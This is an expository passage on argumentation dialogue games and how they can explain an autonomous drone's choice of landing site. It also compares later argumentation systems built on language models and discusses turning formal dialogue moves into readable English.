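The proof of soundness builds a labelling from the opponent's concessions and retractions. At any point in the discussion, every conceded argument is labelled "in", every retracted argument "out", and all others "undecided". This labelling is always strongly admissible, which adds one condition to admissibility.

In an admissible labelling, every defeater of an argument labelled in must be labelled out, and every argument labelled out must have at least one defeater labelled in. An argument may be left undecided without a reason. An admissible labelling can still contain circular support. One admissible labelling of the eight-argument graph, for example, labels A, C, E and G in, labels B, D and H out, and leaves F undecided. G is in because H is out, and H is out because G is in.

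Min-max numbers expose such circles. They follow two rules:

- The number of an in argument is one more than the highest number among its defeaters, or 1 if it has none.
- The number of an out argument is one more than the lowest number among its in defeaters.

In the grounded labelling, A gets 1, B and F get 2, C gets 3, D gets 4 and E gets 5. In the labelling that also has G in and H out, G's number would have to be one more than H's, and H's one more than G's. No finite numbers satisfy both, so G and H get ∞. A labelling is strongly admissible if it is admissible and all its numbers are finite.

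*Strong admissibility revisited* interprets the number as the length of a path from the argument back to one that nothing defeats. One player chooses the arguments labelled *in* along the path and tries to keep it short, while the other chooses those labelled *out* and tries to make it long. If the number is infinite, the path never reaches an undefeated argument.

The soundness proof goes through the discussion step by step. At the start, every argument is undecided, so none has a number. A concession adds an in argument whose defeaters are all already out and have finite numbers, so its own number is finite. A retraction adds an out argument that has at least one in defeater with a finite number, so its number is finite too. If the opponent finally concedes the main argument, that argument is in under a strongly admissible labelling. An argument is in under some strongly admissible labelling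 if and only if it is in under the grounded labelling, so the grounded extension contains the main argument.

The players can prove that an argument is accepted without going through the rest of the grounded extension. The proof doesn't depend on how well they play, because the rules allow the opponent to concede only when earlier moves have justified it. This is useful for explanations, since few operators will be practised players.

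Winning the game proves only that the argument follows from the graph. Caminada holds that formal argumentation shows what someone can defend in rational discussion, not what is true. If the drone has a bad rule about airfields, it can win with an argument that uses that rule.

### How the proponent can always win

A proponent who has computed the grounded labelling can use the min-max numbers to choose moves. Whenever the opponent plays CB(X), the proponent replies with the lowest-numbered defeater of X that is labelled "in". Caminada proves that this strategy wins against any opponent if the main argument is in the grounded extension.

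The proponent always has a reply. The main argument is in, so every defeater the opponent can raise is out. Every out argument has a defeater that is in, which the proponent can play, and all the defeaters of that reply are out as well.

The proponent also never causes a repeat. The numbers fall along each line of discussion, as in E (5), D (4), C (3), B (2), A (1), so an argument cannot return while the players are still discussing it. Rule 2 prevents the opponent from raising a retracted objection again. The proponent never needs to repeat a conceded argument, because the opponent must immediately retract any new objection that this argument defeats. The two players cannot use the same argument, since the proponent plays only arguments that are in and the opponent can raise only arguments that are out.

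The number of arguments is finite, so the discussion must end. When nothing is repeated and the proponent answers every objection, it can end only when the opponent has no more objections. By then the opponent has conceded everything the proponent claimed, including the main argument.

In such a discussion, every argument that comes up appears in exactly two moves. Either the proponent claims it and the opponent concedes it, or the opponent raises it and then retracts it. The number of moves is therefore

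2 × (number of in arguments + number of out arguments),

counted in the labelling that the discussion has built. The discussion of E settles the five arguments A to E, which is why it takes ten moves.

The lowest-number strategy does not always give the shortest discussion. In one of Caminada's examples, the proponent can answer an objection in two ways. One reply faces four objections, but the same argument defeats them all. The other faces a single objection, but the chain of arguments behind it is longer. The first reply has the lower number and leads to a discussion of 16 moves, while the second leads to one of 14. Caminada conjectures that the strategy gives the shortest discussion when the proponent bases it on the smallest strongly admissible labelling that labels the main argument *in*. *Strong admissibility revisited* left open how to find that labelling. A human listener might find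 the 14-move discussion harder to follow, since it has a longer chain of replies to keep in mind.

Caminada calculates that the work of choosing and checking all the moves grows no faster than the cube of the number of arguments in the graph, which keeps the computation manageable.

The three games compare as follows:

| | Standard Grounded Game | Grounded Persuasion Game | Grounded Discussion Game |
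|---|---|---|---|
| Is one won game a proof? | no | yes | yes |
| Does the proponent have a winning strategy for every accepted argument? | yes | no | yes |
| How does the length of a proof grow? | exponentially in the worst case | linearly | linearly |
| Can the opponent concede a point? | no | yes | yes |
| Who raises the objections? | opponent | proponent | opponent |

The Grounded Discussion Game meets all of Caminada's formal requirements, but he had not yet tested with people whether it feels like an ordinary discussion.

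### What a lost discussion does not prove

A proponent can lose the Grounded Discussion Game even when its argument is in the grounded extension. Suppose the proponent plays HTB(E), the opponent plays CB(D), and the proponent answers with G instead of C. The opponent then plays CB(H), and the proponent can only repeat G, which ends the discussion. The proponent loses, although E is in the grounded extension, because it chose an undecided defeater of D.

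To prove that the grounded semantics does not accept an argument, one must rule out every possible win for the proponent. This would matter if the operator and the drone exchanged roles. An operator who defended flying to the base and lost might have chosen the wrong moves, even if the argument was acceptable. But if a drone with a correct labelling follows the lowest-number strategy and still loses, its main argument is not in the grounded extension, because the strategy would otherwise have won.

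### The drone's discussion

In the drone's graph of 12 arguments, *Fly-B* has two defeaters, *A-not-B* and *Base-not-B*. In the Grounded Discussion Game, the drone defends *Fly-B* like this:

| No. | Player | Move | Content or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | drone | HTB(*Fly-B*) | The drone should fly to airfield B. |
| 2 | operator | CB(*A-not-B*) | A is usable, so not B. |
| 3 | drone | HTB(*A-unusable*) | A is not usable. |
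| 4 | operator | CONCEDE(*A-unusable*) | Nothing defeats it. |
| 5 | operator | RETRACT(*A-not-B*) | The operator has conceded its defeater. |
| 6 | operator | CB(*Base-not-B*) | The base is reachable, so not B. |
| 7 | drone | HTB(*Base-unreachable*) | The base is not reachable. |
| 8 | operator | CONCEDE(*Base-unreachable*) | Nothing defeats it. |
| 9 | operator | RETRACT(*Base-not-B*) | The operator has conceded its defeater. |
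| 10 | operator | CONCEDE(*Fly-B*) | The operator has retracted both its defeaters. |

The discussion takes ten moves and covers five arguments, whose min-max numbers are 3, 2, 1, 2 and 1 in order of appearance. The other seven arguments never come up, although the grounded labelling settles all 12. If the operator brought up the base before airfield A, the moves would come in a different order, but their number and the result would stay the same.

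If the drone claimed HTB(*Fly-A*) instead, the operator would answer CB(*A-unusable*) and the drone would lose, because nothing defeats *A-unusable*. The drone would have no other reply, so this particular loss does prove that the grounded extension doesn't contain *Fly-A*.

The other two games also give the right result for *Fly-B*. In the Standard Grounded Game, the strategy tree has two short branches, and the Grounded Persuasion Game takes 12 moves. The weaknesses of these games appear only in graphs where lines of discussion share arguments or where arguments defeat each other in a loop. The drone's small graph has neither, but a larger set of rules could easily produce a graph with both.

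The operator can raise only objections that appear as defeats in the graph. For example, the operator cannot answer *A-unusable* by pointing out that airfield A is normally usable. That attack failed because the rule behind it is weaker, so the graph has no arrow for it. None of the four moves lets the operator question the ranking of the rules or ask how the drone knows that visibility is low.

### The Socratic game for the preferred semantics

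The Grounded Discussion Game cannot help a drone choose between the airfield arguments *Near* and *Long*, which defeat each other. If the drone plays HTB(*Near*), its opponent replies with CB(*Long*), and the drone has to repeat *Near* and loses. It loses in the same way if it starts with *Long*. The preferred semantics, which accepts each argument in one of its extensions, has a separate game.

Caminada, Dvořák and Vesic, in *Preferred Semantics as Socratic Discussion*, modelled this game on the way Socrates questions people in Plato's dialogues. Socrates tests whether the other person's views are consistent, without putting forward a view of his own. For example, he gets Menexenus to agree that two people are friends even if only one of them loves the other. After a few more questions, Menexenus says that neither is a friend unless both love, and he admits that he has contradicted himself.

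The game has two players, M (Menexenus) and S (Socrates). M opens by saying that the main argument is in, meaning that M has a reasonable position that accepts it. S picks an argument that defeats any one M has put forward, points out that it must be out in M's position, and asks why. M must answer with an argument that defeats it. M may repeat an answer, but S may not repeat a question. S wins if M has no answer, or if both players have used the same argument, because M's position then contains a contradiction. M wins when S runs out of questions.

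With *Near* as the main argument, M says that *Near* is in. S asks why *Long* is out, and M answers that *Near* is in. S has no more questions, so M wins in three moves. M's answer is circular, but the game allows this because it tests only whether the position is coherent.

Now suppose a third argument, *Circle*, is that the drone should keep circling, and both *Near* and *Long* defeat it. M says that *Circle* is in, and S asks why *Near* is out. M answers that *Long* is in. S then points out that *Long* also defeats *Circle* and so must be out, which contradicts M's answer. M loses, and a different answer would not have helped.

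As in the Grounded Discussion Game, a single win in the Socratic game proves that the main argument is accepted, and M has a winning strategy whenever some preferred extension contains that argument. If M bases the answers on an admissible labelling with no unnecessary out arguments, a discussion takes 2n + 1 moves, where n is the number of out arguments. Finding the labelling that gives the shortest discussion is hard. Even checking that a given labelling has the fewest possible out arguments is coNP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

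According to Caminada, winning the Socratic game shows that a reasonable person can accept an argument, while winning the other game shows that a reasonable person has to accept it. A drone could win the Socratic game for *Near* and then win it again for *Long*. Caminada and colleagues point out that the two semantics agree in graphs without loops. The drone's graph of 12 arguments has no loops, so either game would support *Fly-B* and reject *Fly-A*.

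Sceptical acceptance is a stricter use of the preferred semantics that accepts an argument only if every preferred extension contains it. It can accept arguments that the grounded semantics leaves undecided. Suppose *Land* is the argument for landing at one of the two airfields, and *Circle* is its only defeater. One preferred extension contains *Near* and the other contains *Long*. *Near* and *Long* each defeat *Circle*, so both extensions contain *Land*. The grounded extension is still empty because each of these arguments has a defeater.

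Proving *Land* this way means covering both cases, and the number of cases can grow quickly. A graph with ten separate pairs like *Near* and *Long* has 2^10 = 1,024 preferred extensions. Winning a Socratic game shows only that one suitable extension exists, so it can't prove that an argument belongs to every preferred extension. Other researchers have designed games for sceptical preferred acceptance, but Caminada left them out of his survey because he saw no link between them and natural forms of discussion.

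## Answering a user's question, and when the answer explains the choice

An operator watching the drone on a screen sees it act and wants to know why. The Aberdeen software turned such questions into dialogues about arguments and let the operator correct the facts behind the answers. Whether an answer gives the real reason for an action depends on how the drone chose it.

### The parts of the software

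The program uses three sets of data, and a developer can replace each one to adapt the program from drones to delivery vans. The plan is a workflow, a file that lists the actions, their order and the choice points. The rule base contains the strict and defeasible rules about the domain. The lexicon pairs the symbols in those rules with English phrases.

Caminada and colleagues describe three components that use this data. An argument engine builds arguments from the rules and computes which to accept, a text generator puts arguments into English, and a graphics component draws the plan. A controller calls these components and combines their output. The screen has a drawing of the plan at the top, with a written summary below it on the left and the dialogue on the right.

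When the drone reaches a choice point, the conclusions of the accepted arguments determine its next action. Under the running example's rules, the grounded extension contains *Fly-B*, so the drone announces a flight to airfield B. The engine only chooses among the branches of the ready-made plan.

### From a question to an answer

The prototype couldn't parse English, so users had to type symbols. In the van version, a driver types `why out Perth1` to ask why the system rejected the road to Perth on the outward journey. The controller sends the query to the argument engine, which returns the relevant arguments, and the text generator puts them into words. The driver can then question a statement in the reply, for example with `why traffic_very_slow`. Tintarev and Kutlak point out that the dialogue can stay short even when the knowledge base is very large, because users decide how much they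 need to know.

The wording of a question determines who plays which role in the proof dialogue. If the user asks why something holds, the system is the proponent and defends it. If the user asks why something does not hold, the system is the opponent, and the user has to defend the rejected statement.

For the drone, "Why airfield B?" leads to the ten-move discussion from the previous section. "Why not the base?" takes only two moves under the rules of the Grounded Discussion Game:

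| No. | Player | Move | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | operator | HTB(*Fly-base*) | The drone should fly to its base. |
| 2 | drone | CB(*Base-unreachable*) | With a malfunction, it can't reach the base. |

Nothing defeats *Base-unreachable*, so the operator has no reply and loses. The operator had no better move, so this loss proves that the grounded extension doesn't contain *Fly-base*.

### Was the prototype's game unsound?

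The prototype ran the older Grounded Persuasion Game, which the team called unsound in their 2020 book chapter. If it is unsound, the drone could win a dialogue about an argument that isn't accepted under the grounded semantics, and no answer from the prototype would be reliable.

Caminada's 2015 comparison of the games contradicts this. The game is sound. Its fault, which the chapter misnames, is that the proponent has no winning strategy for some accepted arguments.

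The fault matters for "why" questions, where the drone is the proponent and could lose even when its choice is correct. This can't happen with "why not" questions about an action the drone has rightly rejected, because soundness prevents the operator from winning.

However, the game has another problem with "why not" questions. Its proponent must list all the arguments against its own claim, so an operator who asked "Why not the base?" would have to name *Base-unreachable*, the objection the operator wanted to learn about. In the published exchanges the drone, not the operator, names the objection, so the prototype seems not to have enforced this rule on users.

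### Correcting a fact

Suppose the operator asks why the drone rejected airfield A, and the answer is that visibility is low and the airfield has no instrument landing system. The operator knows that the airfield does have one, which the drone failed to detect. The operator deletes the fact noILSA, and the program recomputes the choice.

*A-unusable* depended on that fact, so the drone loses two arguments, leaving ten arguments and five of the eight defeats. Nothing now defeats *A-usable*, *A-not-B* or *Fly-A*, and *A-not-B* defeats *Fly-B*. Six arguments are in, four are out, and the drone flies to airfield A. The malfunction still keeps it away from its base. The dialogue can then restart, and if the operator asks "Why not B?", the drone can answer that A is usable.

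The operator has to delete the fact because no argument can defeat it. Similarly, the van driver in Tintarev and Kutlak's example needs two commands to correct the vehicle's weight, one to delete the old figure and one to add the new. Without the deletion, both weights would remain in the knowledge base.

Deleting a fact is riskier than it looks. The drone now flies to A because it has no accepted argument against doing so, but it still has no record of an instrument landing system there. An operator who deleted the fact merely because it seemed doubtful would send the drone to a runway in low visibility based on a default.

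Users could also add rules, remove them, or add exceptions to them. For instance, they could exempt ploughed roads from the rule that snow closes a road. Such a change affects every later choice that uses the rule.

These corrections could move the drone from one branch of its plan to another, but adding a fourth landing site would require a new plan. Caminada and colleagues left the use of arguments in making and revising plans to future work.

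### ABDA, a later program

In 2020 Caminada and Uebis presented ABDA, which uses the Grounded Discussion Game instead. The user writes the rules in a text file, with the strict rules first. The defeasible rules follow in blocks, each stronger than the one before. The drone's file would have three facts, followed by blocks of one, six and two rules.

A user can enter `warranted flyBase` to check whether the grounded semantics accepts an argument for flying to the base, and ABDA would reply that it doesn't. The command `discuss flyBase` then starts a discussion. ABDA defends the statement if the semantics accepts it, and otherwise the user has to defend it. ABDA can always defend a correct answer by following the game's winning strategy.

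ABDA displays its arguments as nested rules, such as (⇒ usableA) ⇒ flyA, which most drone operators would not want to read in flight. Caminada and Uebis left the translation into English to future work, and hoped a doctor could eventually talk to the system as if to a more senior colleague. ABDA answers questions about single statements and has no plan or choice points, so it would need a connection to the drone's controller before it could explain an action.

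### Why a won dialogue might explain a choice

A faithful explanation gives the reasons that actually produced a choice. The case for treating a won dialogue as a faithful explanation rests on three premises:

1. The agent selected the action because the semantics accepted the argument for it.
2. Winning the dialogue shows that the semantics accepts that argument.
3. The moves show the user the grounds for accepting it.

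Tintarev and Kutlak distinguish explanations that justify a decision from explanations that trace how the system reached it. They class their own system's explanations as justifications and only "to certain extent" as traces. The distinction matters because a justification can be convincing even if the system didn't use it to make the decision.

### When something else made the choice

The Aberdeen software satisfies the first premise at its choice points, because the accepted arguments select the branch. Those arguments don't determine the plan's other features, so the operator can find out why the drone is flying to airfield B but not why the plan includes only three landing sites.

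The premise fails completely if a separate planner or a neural network makes the choice and somebody writes matching rules afterwards. For example, a network trained on past flights might pick airfield B because most of those flights ended there. An engineer might then write the rules of the running example, which also favour B. The drone could win every dialogue about *Fly-B*, and everything it told the operator about the visibility and the malfunction might be true. But this wouldn't explain the choice, because the network would have picked B in perfect weather too.

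The operator can test whether the arguments control the drone's choice by correcting a fact. If the operator removes noILSA, the rules favour airfield A. If the drone still heads for B, the arguments did not control its choice. A long record of agreement between the rules and the network is weaker evidence of control, since the two may agree on routine flights and differ in an emergency.

Arguments can also limit a choice without settling it. When the semantics accepts both *Fly-A* and *Fly-base*, as it can under the drone's rules, some other mechanism has to pick one. The drone could win a dialogue about either argument, but neither dialogue would explain why it preferred one site to the other.

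A program that answers questions about past choices has to save the facts it used when it chose. Suppose visibility at A improves after the drone has landed at B, and the drone updates its facts. A dialogue that used the new facts would support landing at A and would not explain why the drone landed at B.

### When the rules are false

The second premise follows from the soundness of the game, but a player can still win by relying on false rules. Such rules weaken the dialogue more as a justification than as an explanation.

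When the drone wrongly reports that airfield A has no instrument landing system, it still gives the operator the actual reason for its choice, so the operator knows which fact to delete. But an operator deciding whether to confirm the flight needs to know whether the drone's reasons are good, and the fact that the drone won the argument can't establish that.

### Why one rule outranks another

The third premise is only partly true, because the dialogue omits the rules' strengths, which the drone needed to choose a landing site.

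An operator might accept that visibility at A is low but ask why this should override the default that the airfield is usable. It overrides the default because one rule has strength 3 and the other has strength 2. No move in the game can express this, and the numbers would not explain why the rules are ranked that way. Whoever wrote the rules may have followed a safety regulation or guessed.

The 2020 chapter recognizes the problem and suggests extended argumentation frameworks, in which preferences are themselves arguments and an argument can attack an attack. The drone could have an argument that a specific warning about an airfield should override a general default, which would block the attack by *A-usable* on *A-unusable*. The operator could then ask for the reason behind the ranking and object to it. Some preferences would still have no further argument supporting them, but the dialogue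 would show the operator what they are.

The chapter also suggests timed argumentation frameworks, in which an argument can hold for a limited period, because ASPIC− can't represent time. If *Low-visibility* held only until three o'clock and the drone would reach airfield A at ten past, it would no longer count against landing there. In another case, the drone could explain that it can't wait for conditions to improve because it has to land by half past two.

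According to the chapter, both kinds of framework existed only in abstract form, and someone would first have to work out how to build their arguments from rules, which the team listed as future work. The program by Bowers and colleagues still gives each rule a strength, so why one rule outranks another remains unexplained there too.

### Agents built on language models

Many newer agents use a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. If such an agent flies the drone to airfield B, an operator can ask why and get a fluent answer. But the model generates this answer after the choice, and nothing ensures that the reasons in the answer are the ones that produced the choice.

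Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, does not solve the problem. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) objects that nothing guarantees that the answer follows from these steps. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) cites work from 2025 which found that such reasoning can leave out factors that affected the answer.

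Alternatively, the model can supply the arguments and a separate procedure can compute the decision from them. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) describes this division of work, in which a language model turns ordinary text into a formal framework and an engine reasons over it. The first premise then holds by design, provided the engine's result is the actual decision.

### Computing a decision from the model's arguments

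Freedman and colleagues call their version argumentative LLMs, or ArgLLMs. The model writes an argument for a claim and an argument against it, and can then do the same for each of those arguments. It gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1. A fixed formula combines the scores into a final strength for the claim, and the system accepts the claim if this strength is above 0.5.

The formula first combines the attackers of an argument. If their strengths are *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, their joint strength is *a* = 1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂)…, or 0 if there are none. The joint strength *s* of the supporters works the same way. An argument with base score *b* then has this final strength:

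- *b* + (1 − *b*)(*s* − *a*) if the supporters are at least as strong as the attackers;
- *b* − *b*(*a* − *s*) if the attackers are stronger.

Suppose the claim that the drone should fly to airfield B has a neutral base score of 0.5. The model gives one argument for it, the long runway, scored 0.8, and one against it, a crosswind, scored 0.6. The table shows the result and how some changes affect it.

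| Change | Final strength | Fly to B? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60 | yes |
| operator lowers the runway's score to 0.5 | 0.45 | no |
| operator removes the runway argument | 0.20 | no |
| operator removes the crosswind argument | 0.90 | yes |

Such corrections resemble the deletion of facts in the Aberdeen software. Freedman and colleagues proved that, under this formula, raising the score of an argument for a claim never lowers the claim's final strength. In one of their examples, the system wrongly rejected a claim because the model had scored a fallacious counterargument at 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5 reversed the verdict. Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026) built *ArgLLM-App*, a web program that displays these arguments and lets users dispute them.

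The claim's own base score is a weak point. It can be neutral, as in the table, or the model can estimate it. If the model rated the claim about airfield B at 0.9, lowering the runway's score to 0.5 would still leave the claim with a final strength of 0.81. The drone would fly to B mainly because of a number that the model gave no argument for. Rule strengths in the Aberdeen system have a similar problem.

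However, an estimated base score often improves accuracy. Freedman and colleagues tested GPT-4o on medical claims, using one argument for each side, and found that it was right 74% of the time with a neutral base score and 83% with an estimated one. It was right 85% of the time when asked directly. Across all their tests, which used models from 2023 and 2024, they judged the method comparable with chain-of-thought prompting.

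In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) obtained a less favorable result with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model alone correctly judged the outcomes of 74.4% of debates and discussions from six datasets, while ArgLLM reached 65.7% at best. Their own method, Qnt-Arg, generates arguments from the viewpoints of the actual speakers and reached 78.4%. But it too starts from a model's estimate of the answer, and accuracy fell when they replaced this estimate with a neutral score. The more accurate versions depend partly on a judgment that no argument explains.

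### Systems in which the model still decides

Han and colleagues also tested Qlt-Arg, which is closer to the Aberdeen approach because it uses the grounded semantics. It treats retrieved pieces of evidence as arguments, and when two conflict, the more credible one attacks the other. The program computes the grounded extension and tells a language model which pieces are in it, and the model gives the final answer.

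This arrangement improved fact-checking accuracy, but it violates the first premise because the model also receives the rejected evidence and can rely on it. A proof dialogue could correctly show that a piece of evidence is in the grounded extension without showing that it influenced the answer. The same would apply to a drone whose language model received the accepted arguments as advice and then picked an airfield.

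*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a mixed case. Several instances of a language model propose answers and argue about them, and the program computes a strength for each answer. To measure how much an argument mattered, the program removes that argument's link to the graph and recomputes the strengths. In the drone example, removing the runway argument lowers the claim's strength from 0.60 to 0.20. Jin and colleagues call the result a "verifiable causal attribution", in contrast to a rationale written afterwards.

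However, removing arguments one at a time can understate their importance. If a second argument for airfield B also had a score of 0.8, the claim would have a strength of 0.68. Removing either argument would lower it only to 0.60, but removing both would lower it to 0.20 and reverse the choice.

ARGORA can also override the answer its graph supports. A language model that cannot see the graph rates the competing answers. If it favours a different answer with enough extra confidence, the program looks for a single link whose removal would make that answer win, and removes it if the gain in agreement outweighs the disturbance to the graph. The altered graph then supports the final answer, but an explanation that left out the override would be unfaithful, because the program changed the graph in response to the outside rating.

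### Choosing among actions

The system closest to the drone's problem is ArgEval, by Dejl and colleagues, which ranks treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads clinical guidelines and prepares a general set of arguments for and against each treatment. Each argument has a condition, such as a limit on the patient's general fitness. For each patient, the model extracts the relevant details from a written description. The program then drops the arguments whose conditions the patient doesn't meet, and the formula scores each treatment.

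Because all patients share the general arguments, a correction made for one patient also applies to others. Dejl and colleagues tested this with a version that had ranked two unsuitable treatments too high for one patient. After they adjusted some scores and clarified the descriptions of two patient details, the share of recommendations that matched the reference labels rose from 80.1% to 87.8% across 360 invented patients and nine treatments. The researchers made the corrections themselves, and the labels came from an algorithm that an oncologist had reviewed, so the test does not establish how well doctors would make such corrections with real cases.

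Estimated base scores made ArgEval worse, but not ArgLLM. Dejl and colleagues suggest that a treatment with a high general score may still be wrong for a specific patient. An agent choosing among actions may therefore not need an unexplained initial judgment to be accurate.

One of the two errors in the case study came from the step before the arguments. The arguments against surgery were correct, but the model failed to identify that they applied to a tumour in the thalamus, a region deep in the brain. The graph faithfully showed how the program computed its score, but not why the model made this error or generated these arguments rather than others. In the Aberdeen system, the operator can at least trace the rules back to a person who wrote them.

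These experiments covered claims, debates, evidence and treatments, but in none of them did an agent carry out a plan. For a drone that runs on a language model, the first premise would hold only if the controller executed whichever action the argument engine selected and the model had no other way to steer. An operator could check this as before, by changing an argument in a way that should reverse the choice and watching where the drone goes.

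## Putting the dialogue into natural language

Few drone operators could follow a discussion of moves such as HTB(*A-unusable*) and CB(*Base-not-B*), so a program has to translate them into English. The proofs about the game cover only the formal moves, so if the English version drops a premise or swaps one argument for another, the operator may agree to something the drone never proved.

### What the game leaves to the text generator

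*On Natural Language Generation of Formal Argumentation* (Cerutti, Toniolo and Norman, 2019) describes the usual stages of text generation. The generator selects the content and orders it, then chooses words and ways of joining sentences, and finally applies the grammar. For this it needs a source of knowledge, a goal for the text, a model of the reader and a record of the conversation so far.

The discussion game has already done much of the first step by picking five of the drone's 12 arguments and putting them in order, and the list of earlier moves serves as a record of the dialogue. The program still has to word each move, word the argument inside it, and join the sentences. It also lacks a model of the reader, so it would mention low visibility at airfield A even to an operator who had just read the weather report.

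### Phrase tables, templates and realisers

The simplest method uses a table that pairs each symbol with a phrase, and sentence templates with slots for the phrases. The drone's discussion needs six entries:

| Symbol | Phrase | Phrase for the denial |
|---|---|---|
| flyB | the drone should fly to airfield B | the drone should not fly to airfield B |
| usableA | airfield A is usable | airfield A is not usable |
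| reachBase | the drone can reach its base | the drone cannot reach its base |
| lowVisA | visibility at airfield A is low | visibility at airfield A is not low |
| noILSA | airfield A has no instrument landing system | airfield A has an instrument landing system |
| malfunction | the drone has a malfunction | the drone has no malfunction |

The last column prevents clumsy double negatives. A program can't recognize the "no" in the name noILSA as a negation. If it formed every denial with "it is not the case that", it would deny noILSA by writing "it is not the case that airfield A has no instrument landing system".

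A template for a defeasible rule could be "[premises], so normally [conclusion]". The template for a strict rule would leave out "normally".

Caminada and colleagues used mappings of this kind for rules such as `lvA --> -vlpA`, which means that low visibility at airfield A makes a visual landing there impossible. Their system gave the operator the message "No visual landing at airfield A possible because low visibility at airfield A." The meaning is clear, but the grammar is wrong, apparently because the program put a noun phrase where "because" needs a clause.

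A realiser is a program, such as SimpleNLG, that prevents grammatical mistakes by working out the word forms and their order from a description of the sentence (its subject, verb, tense and so on). NLGlib, a library that began in the Aberdeen project, handles the earlier steps of generating text and leaves the grammar to SimpleNLG or a similar realiser. Somebody still has to write new phrases for every domain.

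A grammatical sentence can still be ambiguous. In the van demonstration by Tintarev and Kutlak, the system answers, "Going through Stirling is faster because the traffic is very slow." The slow traffic is on the direct road to Perth, but a driver could easily think it is on the road through Stirling. The program needs to detect when a reader can't tell which road, airfield or vehicle a phrase refers to. Tintarev and Kutlak planned to improve how the system referred to things and to add aggregation, which combines short sentences into longer ones.

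They left out the exceptions to defeasible rules, on the grounds that such rules describe what is usually true. For the rule that snow closes a road unless a plough has cleared it, the text would mention only the snow. This makes the answer shorter, but a driver who has just passed a plough would want to know about the exception.

### The drone's discussion in English

The next table shows the drone's ten-move discussion in two versions. The literal version uses the phrase table, the template for defeasible rules and a fixed opening for each type of move. The edited version is closer to what two people might say.

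| Move | Literal version | Edited version |
|---|---|---|
| 1, drone | This has to be the case: normally, the drone should fly to airfield B. | The drone should fly to airfield B. |
| 2, operator | This can be the case: normally, airfield A is usable, so normally the drone should not fly to airfield B. | Maybe it could use airfield A instead. |
| 3, drone | This has to be the case: visibility at airfield A is low and airfield A has no instrument landing system, so normally airfield A is not usable. | A isn't usable, because visibility there is low and it has no instrument landing system. |
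| 4, operator | I concede this: visibility at airfield A is low and airfield A has no instrument landing system, so normally airfield A is not usable. | Fair enough. |
| 5, operator | I retract this: normally, airfield A is usable, so normally the drone should not fly to airfield B. | (left out) |
| 6, operator | This can be the case: normally, the drone can reach its base, so normally the drone should not fly to airfield B. | Maybe it could return to base instead. |
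| 7, drone | This has to be the case: the drone has a malfunction, so normally the drone cannot reach its base. | It can't reach its base, because it has a malfunction. |
| 8, operator | I concede this: the drone has a malfunction, so normally the drone cannot reach its base. | Fair enough. |
| 9, operator | I retract this: normally, the drone can reach its base, so normally the drone should not fly to airfield B. | (left out) |
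| 10, operator | I concede this: normally, the drone should fly to airfield B. | Then it should fly to B. |

Editing reduces the text from 191 words to 56. A program could make most of the changes by rule, but they can all lose something:

| Edit | How a program could make it | What the edit can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the retractions | The rules force a retraction once the operator has conceded a defeater, so the program can skip it. | Which objection the operator has given up |
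| Use "maybe" for "this can be the case" | Change the opening for CB moves. | Very little, since the operator claims only that the drone can't rule the argument out |
| Use "it" and "there" | Look up what the last few moves mentioned. | What the word refers to: "it" is the drone in move 2 but airfield A in move 3 |
| Leave out "normally" | Delete the word. | The fact that the rule allows exceptions |
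| Replace "A is usable, so don't fly to B" with "use A instead" | Use a phrase written for this argument, or a language model. | The identity of the argument |

The last edit sounds the most natural but is the riskiest. In move 2, the operator formally argues that A is usable and that the drone therefore shouldn't fly to B. In the edited sentence, the operator instead proposes flying to A, which is a separate argument, *Fly-A*, that doesn't attack *Fly-B* under the drone's rules. The edited exchange still works here only because *A-unusable* happens to defeat both *Fly-A* and the operator's real argument, and it could stop working if the rules changed.

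A program also can't always shorten an argument to its conclusion. Moves 5 and 9 withdraw two different arguments with the same conclusion, that the drone should not fly to B. If the program worded both as "I no longer think the drone should avoid B", the operator would seem to accept flying to B at move 5 and then oppose it again at move 6.

If the program keeps the word "normally", it has to put it after the premises, as the literal version does, so that the word applies to the step from the premises to the conclusion. Putting it first, as in "Normally, A isn't usable, because visibility there is low", suggests that A is foggy on most days.

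### Ambiguous questions and conditionals

The Aberdeen team noticed similar problems in an objection that began "But could it not be the case that". If the sentence continued with "the drone can reach its base", most readers would take it to mean that perhaps the drone can, but it could also mean that perhaps it can't. The actual objection suggested that the drone used no reserve fuel "as it doesn't land on" the first runway. A reader could take this clause as the reason the drone used no reserve fuel, or as the speaker's reason for objecting. Starting with "maybe" solves the first problem, and putting the reason in its own sentence solves the second.

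Listeners often hear "if" as "if and only if". Suppose the program expresses the rule behind *A-not-B* as "If airfield A is usable, the drone normally doesn't fly to B." An operator might wrongly conclude that the drone flies to B whenever A is unusable, but without a malfunction the drone would return to its base.

The program can avoid many of these misunderstandings by using "because" or "so" instead of "if". An argument includes the claim that its premises hold, so "A isn't usable, because visibility is low" is closer to its meaning than a sentence with "if". Only general rules and questions about what would happen need "if". In those cases, the program could mention the other possibility, for example by adding that the drone prefers its base whenever it can get there.

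The Aberdeen team also warned against translating the arrow of classical logic as "if". In classical logic, *p* → *q* is true whenever *p* is false, even when *p* has nothing to do with *q*. People rarely use "if" this way, and a program can't always find a better wording.

### Redundant formulas

Formulas from a planner or a theorem prover (a program that derives conclusions by logic) often include details people wouldn't mention. The Aberdeen team gives the example of a formula specifying that a crane is at one location and not at another. The second part is redundant for anyone who knows that a crane can be in only one place.

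If somebody gives a program this knowledge as a background axiom, the program can drop any part of a formula that follows from the axioms and the rest of the formula. Kutlak and van Deemter used background axioms to simplify formulas in 2015. Calò, van der Werf and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing and Evaluating the Grammatical Framework Approach to Logic-to-Text Generation*, note that the 2015 work did not include a systematic evaluation.

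Whether a statement is redundant also depends on the question. If the drone can land at only one site, saying that it should fly to B implies that it shouldn't fly to its base. But an operator who has just asked about the base needs an answer that mentions it. The listener must also know the one-site axiom, or the shorter text will leave a gap in the explanation.

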